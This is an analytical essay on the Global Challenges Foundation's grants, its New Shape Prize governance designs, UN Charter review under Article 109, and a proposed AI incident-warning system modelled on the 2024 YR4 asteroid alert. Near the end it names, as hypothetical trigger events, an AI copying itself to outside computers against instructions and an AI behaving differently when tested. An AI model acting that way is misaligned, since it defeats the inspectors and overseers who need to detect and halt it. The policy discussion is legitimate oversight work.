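Some of the best support for funding action comes from the researchers. In 2018 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute concluded that its impact depended less on understanding the risks than on turning that understanding into action, and it thought the same was true of the whole field. Baum had already criticised colleagues in 2015 for studying the risks instead of the best ways to reduce them. He argued that the available actions should be ranked, and that a smaller risk may offer a better opportunity. This is a possible defence of the foundation's chapter on asteroids. *Existential Risk* (Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues, 2017), the Global Priorities Project's later report, called for more international capacity because these dangers cross borders and generations.

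In the Global Challenges Foundation's interview *Acting head of Common Security, Michael Wernstedt* (2026), Wernstedt goes further, saying that training even ten thousand people is "a drop in the ocean" if the system stays the same. He wants to deal with root causes, and his examples include international courts and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Baum's advice does not really support this. He meant that researchers should get to know decision-makers, listen to them and find changes they would accept. For AI, that meant talking to the people who build and fund it. This is much more modest than changing the system. Someone could agree with it and still think a new world court is a poor use of money.

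### What the money has achieved

In an early review that listed the foundation among the groups in the field, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, wrote that it had no strong understanding of how more money would reduce catastrophic risks. It nevertheless became the most important funder of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Much of the second grant remained unspent because the faculty could not, and later would not, let FHI hire enough people. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails, an amount of work that its administrators jokingly called "the Oxford".

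FHI did influence governments. According to Sandberg, Toby Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk, and a British prime minister quoted Ord's book at the General Assembly. FHI also helped start the Cambridge centre. Sandberg admits he is biased, but these events can be checked, and they show that research can reach the institutions the foundation wants to change, though not whether they made any catastrophe less likely.

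The foundation's own research has produced less. In its 2015 report, the foundation promised a next phase in which expert surveys, fault trees and simulations would replace its rough probabilities, but the AI chapter in the 2026 report gives no probability.

Advocacy has also produced some concrete results, though the clearest example does not involve the foundation. According to Founders Pledge, the advocacy group Global Shield held a summit in September 2024 on how to carry out an American law on global catastrophic risk. It also worked with Congress to require a new review of the government's plans for continuing to function in a disaster. The law created a demand for research, leading to a risk assessment by the research organisation RAND, which found that the government still had much to learn about these dangers.

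The same thing is happening with AI in Europe. The EU's AI Office received new powers to enforce rules on general-purpose AI in August 2026. In explaining a grant it made that June, Founders Pledge wrote that the office lacked the measurements it needed to use these powers, particularly on AI systems that manipulate people. It gave $400,000 to the research group FAR.AI to develop manipulation tests for the office, and another $100,000 to a team supplying evaluation results. Grants like these would suit the Global Challenges Foundation's mission as well as anything on its present list, because they help an international institution use legal powers it already has.

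## How to change international institutions: new designs, a rewritten Charter or gradual repair

The EU's AI Office already has legal powers, but no international body has comparable powers over most of the dangers on the foundation's list. The foundation first offered a large prize for the detailed design that Szombatfalvy had found missing. It now supports a campaign to revise the UN Charter, along with many smaller efforts to repair existing institutions.

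### The New Shape Prize

In November 2016 the foundation invited anyone in the world to design a better way of making decisions about global dangers, rather than solutions to the dangers themselves. Entrants could propose a new system or a reform of the existing one, in any of six languages and no more than 9,250 words. Connecticut Public's *Win $1 Million For Your Bright Idea To Fix The World* (2017) quotes Mats Andersson, then the foundation's vice chairman, as being "agnostic" about the kind of proposal.

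Fundit's *New Shape Prize* reproduces the rules, which set seven criteria. A model had to serve all humankind and treat people as equals, reach decisions without crippling delays, and include the means to carry them out. It needed enough staff and fairly raised funding. It also had to guarantee international security, allow for its own revision and hold decision-makers to account.

The model also had to be achievable in the foreseeable future, a condition Whitfield quotes in *The Right Question to Save the World?*. The major states would therefore have to find it acceptable. This excluded any plan that required every state to become a democracy, a concession Szombatfalvy had already made in his book. The condition also made the task very hard, because the power to enforce decisions is what major states are least likely to accept.

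The first deadline for entries was 24 May 2017, but the foundation extended it to 30 September. By then it had received 2,702 entries from 122 countries. Dahl, one of the winners, describes the judging in *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*. Regional panels reviewed all the entries, a global panel picked about a hundred semi-finalists, and 14 finalists defended their proposals before a jury of eight, which included a former president of Kiribati. The foundation named three winners in Stockholm on 29 May 2018, six months later than planned. Its website dates one winner's prize to 2017, probably because the contest was officially called the "Global Challenges Prize 2017".

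In the rules, the foundation promised to pay out the whole $5 million prize fund, with at least $1 million for the best entry or entries. Three winners received $600,000 each, a total of $1.8 million, or 36 percent of the fund. Democracy Without Borders, whose director had reached the semi-finals, pointed out the difference at the time. The foundation's reason for paying less is unclear. Perhaps the jury found no complete answer, since the foundation then planned to rework the best ideas into "more holistic models".

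### Three winning designs

In *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, Lopez-Claros, Groff and Dahl propose turning the UN General Assembly into a world legislature that could pass binding laws on peace, security and the global environment. Its 758 seats would depend on population, from 40 for each of the three largest countries to one for each of the 40 smallest. National parliaments would choose the members at first, and after 16 years voters would elect all of them.

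An Executive Council of 24 members would replace the Security Council, and no state would have a veto. Important decisions would need 16 votes, including a majority of the eight most populous members and a majority of the other 16. Any four of those eight could therefore block a decision together. The International Court of Justice could rule on disputes without the consent of the states involved. The UN would have a standing force of 500,000 to a million volunteers. Lopez-Claros and colleagues estimate that a force of 800,000 would cost $70 billion a year, about 4 percent of what the world spent on its armed forces in 2016.

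This is the closest of the three to what Szombatfalvy wanted, and the only one with courts and soldiers to enforce decisions. It would be hard for some states to accept. Only the three most populous states would have permanent seats, so Russia, Britain and France would have to agree to lose their seats as well as their vetoes. China would have to hold a national vote for Assembly members, a large political change of the kind the contest rules tried to exclude. Lopez-Claros and colleagues answer that plans which look impossible can become possible after a severe crisis, as the UN and the European Union did after the Second World War. That is true, but the plan would then depend on the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

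In *A Truly Global Partnership* (2018), Natalie Samarasinghe, who then ran the United Nations Association in Britain, starts from the opposite judgement. She calls Security Council reform a "red herring", because there are plenty of ideas for it but no political will. She would leave the Charter alone and change the governing bodies of the UN's agencies, which their member states can do themselves. Her model is the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers have voted beside governments since 1919. An agency with 193 member states would also admit 64 companies, 64 non-profit organisations and 64 youth organisations as dues-paying members. The agencies would then hand over most of their development work, which takes about three-quarters of UN funding, to outside bidders. That would free the UN for tasks that others cannot easily do, such as negotiating an end to conflicts.

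States could accept this more easily, but partly because it asks less of them. Nobody would gain the power to bind a government that refuses to disarm or cut emissions. Samarasinghe hopes that better crisis prevention would slowly make the Security Council less important. She also miscalculates how much money companies would contribute. She says ten companies with revenues of $5 billion each would raise $500 million by paying 0.01 percent of revenue, but they would raise only $5 million. They would have to pay 1 percent to raise $500 million. The error matters because shared costs are her main incentive for states to share their votes.

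*AI-Supported Global Governance through Bottom-Up Deliberation* (Zanganehpour, 2018) proposes a system that bypasses national governments. Everyone would have a digital identity on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, so the system could verify people without revealing their names to one another. People would draft proposals with an AI tool that helps find facts and improve the language and structure, and others would debate them online. A second tool, similar to the existing platform Pol.is, would search the opinions of large groups for points on which opponents agree, and a simulator would estimate the trade-offs between rival proposals. The most popular ideas would go to citizens' parliaments for cities, countries and the world. The results would be tested in special zones before being applied more widely.

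Soushiant Zanganehpour's plan is attractive partly because it could test his assumption that ordinary citizens would make concessions for the common good that leaders dare not make. But a citizens' parliament without legal authority can only advise. He accepts this in the short run and would lobby governments to adopt the best ideas.

Whoever runs the tools would also gain influence, since an AI system that rewrites proposals and identifies areas of agreement affects what people vote on. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends open-source public platforms so that public bodies depend less on private suppliers. It expects the democratic gains from AI to remain partial and fragile unless those bodies also hire or train staff who understand the technology. Zanganehpour's plan would face this problem on the largest possible scale. He also had a commercial interest in the plan, as the founder of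 Swae, a company with a tool for drafting proposals like the one he describes.

### What the prize achieved

In *Rise of the Prize*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Evanoff doubted that a contest was the right method. He compared it with the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million to the first team to build a private spaceship that could carry three people to a height of 100 kilometres twice in two weeks. He argued that the judges of an essay contest have no such obvious test of success, so they may well reward the wrong entries, and that ideas are of little use until someone carries them out.

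The results support him. The jury gave equal prizes to a plan that rewrites the Charter, one that deliberately leaves it alone and one that bypasses governments. These plans rest on incompatible views of what states would accept. Backing several ideas makes sense for a research fund when nobody knows which will work, and the foundation could offer that defence, but its contest rules required entries to be acceptable to major states.

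Whitfield objected to the question itself. The foundation had named climate change, other environmental damage, political violence, extreme poverty and population growth as the problems to manage. By Whitfield's count, only five of the 23 existential risks in a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom fitted that list, and a superintelligent AI escaping human control was not among the five. The omission is strange, because AI had been on the foundation's list of risks a year earlier.

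It may have done little harm, since entrants had to design a general system. The shortlist in the Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library* even includes a "World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks". But a system that suits one danger can fail against another. For example, a legislature that needs several years to pass a law might manage population growth but be too slow for AI.

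The foundation had promised to support the winning ideas. In June 2018 it started five international working groups to refine proposals, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *The New Shape Process (NSP)* (2018). Lopez-Claros and colleagues wanted a world conference in 2020 to begin the reform, but states have still not held a general review of the Charter. The foundation now supports the Global Governance Forum, which argues for such a review. It is unclear whether the forum grew out of the winning entry.

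No UN agency appears to have adopted Samarasinghe's four-way membership. She stayed close to the UN and helped run the public consultation for its 75th anniversary. She gave her *Remarks to the Coalition for the UN We Need Global Town Hall* (2021) as co-founder of Together First, a movement of several hundred non-governmental organisations. She is now a senior adviser to the foundation.

Zanganehpour's company has applied his idea on a smaller scale. MIT Solve's *Swae for Cities* presents the company's software as a way for cities and organisations to collect proposals from people they seldom hear from. A city that has asked for ideas is more likely to act on them, which avoids much of the problem of authority, but collecting proposals for a city is very different from managing global risks.

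### Rewriting the UN Charter

Article 109 allows states to call a general conference to review the Charter, but they have never done so. Calling one requires the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly (129 of 193 member states) and any nine of the Security Council's 15 members. The five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) cannot veto this decision. They also could not veto anything during the conference, as Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* emphasises, because each state would have one vote.

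The permanent members regain their veto at the ratification stage. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes at the conference, and then two-thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent members, must ratify it. The United Nations' *Chapter XVIII* sets the same ratification rule for ordinary amendments. The conference could therefore recommend abolishing the veto against the wishes of all five, but any one of them could keep it by not ratifying the change.

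The drafters included the review in 1945 as a concession to the many countries that opposed the veto, according to Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Reviving the UN Charter After 80 Years*. They also made a conference easier to call if ten years passed without one. According to Peace Magazine's *Article 109 Coalition*, the Cold War prevented a review in 1955, and attempts in the 1960s and 1990s stalled, often because the United States opposed them.

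The Article 109 Coalition, which the foundation supports, began its public campaign in September 2025. Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA* shows former prime ministers of New Zealand and Belgium at the launch. One argument for reviewing the UN Charter is fairness. Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* notes that only 50 countries took part in the 1945 talks, when most of Africa was under colonial rule. Another argument is that the UN copes badly with new problems, and Minderoo Foundation, a backer of the coalition, counts AI as one of them. Quincy Institute (2024), an American foreign policy think tank, wanted states to vote for a review before the end of 2025, mainly to reform the Security Council, but they did not do so by then.

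The usual fear is that governments would use a review to remove the Charter's protections, such as its ban on wars of aggression. Samarasinghe warned in her prize entry that, with so few principled leaders, reform might be "a chance for leaders to dismantle what we have". The foundation deserves credit for taking advice from someone who has warned against the kind of reform it supports, provided it listens to her.

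The ratification rule addresses much of this fear. One permanent member, or any 65 states, could block a harmful amendment by declining to ratify it, and the present Charter would stay in force if the conference failed. *Reviving Article 109*, by the world federalist organisation WFM-IGP, adds that avoiding reform is also dangerous, because if the UN stays paralysed, states will build substitutes outside it, with no duty to preserve what the Charter got right.

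But the rule protects only the Charter's text, and large states could still weaken the ban on aggression by openly disowning it at a conference. Much would depend on how states organise the talks, which is the subject of the Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*. The rule can also block good amendments as easily as bad ones.

Permanent members have yielded to pressure for reform before. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 to 15 seats. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained, yet all five permanent members had ratified the change by 1965. This suggests that pressure from a large majority can win a moderate reform, but because the amendment left the vetoes untouched, it is weak evidence that a permanent member would give up its own power. The United States and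 China, the two leading AI powers, could each block any amendment that gave the UN authority over AI.

The foundation has not committed to a particular outcome. In the conclusion to its 2026 report, staff members Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin Pape criticise the Security Council's "veto-weighted structure" and say they support efforts to reform it, but do not say what should replace the veto.

### Repairing what exists

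Most of that conclusion covers changes that need no new Charter. The staff call for three "shifts" and illustrate each with their partners' work.

The staff first want institutions to treat risks as connected and to act before a crisis. Examples include SIPRI's research on how conflicts in cyberspace and outer space could become nuclear, a proposed council for climate and nature, and a UN commissioner for future generations. They also want to restore the legitimacy of international law, which they think suffers when states respect it selectively. Courts need independence and money, and lawyers need to fill gaps in the law, as Article 36 is trying to do with its campaign on autonomous weapons. Another partner, Stop Ecocide International, wants the International Criminal Court to be able to prosecute the mass destruction of nature. Finally, the staff want to include the countries of the Global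 South, which have too little influence over decisions that affect them. As examples of this work, they mention groups that arrange talks between vulnerable and powerful states, and the Article 109 Coalition.

These headings are so broad that they cover nearly everything the foundation supports, including Charter reform. The staff explain that some institutions adapt from within while new ideas develop alongside them. This view is sensible, but it doesn't help a funder choose between a commissioner, a court and a citizens' assembly.

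Gradual repair can also become little more than cost-cutting. According to United Nations University, experts have called UN80, the UN's current reform programme, a "technocratic coping strategy" for its shortage of cash, and UN staff complain that rapid cuts could severely weaken key functions. The best reply to this criticism is that patient work within the present system has sometimes produced effective institutions, and the foundation's report contains a good example.

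### A warning at one percent

On 27 December 2024 a telescope station in Chile reported an asteroid, 2024 YR4. A month later, astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 at 1.3 percent. Rules already in place required an international warning for any object larger than 10 metres with more than a 1 percent chance of impact. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs therefore notified every member state, which it had never had to do before.

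When an object is over 50 metres, a group of 20 space agencies also considers how to deflect it. Kofler, who works at the office, says the group met and decided that it was too early to plan a mission. The estimated chance of impact rose to 3.1 percent and then fell to 0.004 percent by 24 February 2025, as more observations came in.

Mineur and colleagues point out that no comparable procedure exists for one climate tipping point, the collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, although they consider that risk far higher. The contrast is even greater than they suggest, because 2024 YR4, at about 60 metres across, could have destroyed a city but did not threaten a large part of humanity.

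Still, asteroids are an unusually easy case, because no state profits from one and the first response requires little more than telescope time. Governments have had warnings about climate change for decades and have often been unwilling to pay to address it. A trigger would help only if it committed them to specific action.

A trigger for AI would need a different kind of threshold, because nobody can calculate the probability of losing control of AI the way three centres independently calculated the asteroid's orbit. The foundation's 2015 range was so wide that a threshold of 1 percent would be useless. Governments would have to choose events that inspectors can observe, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers against instructions or, for military AI, a false alarm that led software to recommend a nuclear response. States would first have to agree on a list, and Garcia notes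 that they have no universally accepted framework even for the risks of military AI.

Someone would also have to detect the event. Astronomers in many countries can check a report about an asteroid, but most evidence about AI systems is held by companies and armed forces that have reasons to keep it secret. A working trigger would need a legal duty to report, protection for whistleblowers, and inspectors with access to the systems. Inspectors could still miss something if an AI system behaved differently when it recognised a test.

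Governments would also have to agree on the response in advance. They had almost eight years before the asteroid 2024 YR4 could have struck, but a serious AI incident might leave them only days. Halting an AI project is expensive, so false alarms would cost more and developers would press for a high threshold. To address this, an AI agreement could follow the asteroid rules, which set a lower threshold for warning governments than for planning a mission. It could require prompt notice of every listed incident, but a temporary halt only after the most serious ones. This would be a version of the "tail risk treaties" that Cambridge researchers proposed in the overview the foundation funded.

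States could begin with the notices without changing the Charter, as they did when they built the asteroid system through an existing UN committee. Compulsory inspections and halts would need a treaty, which would achieve little unless the United States and China joined.
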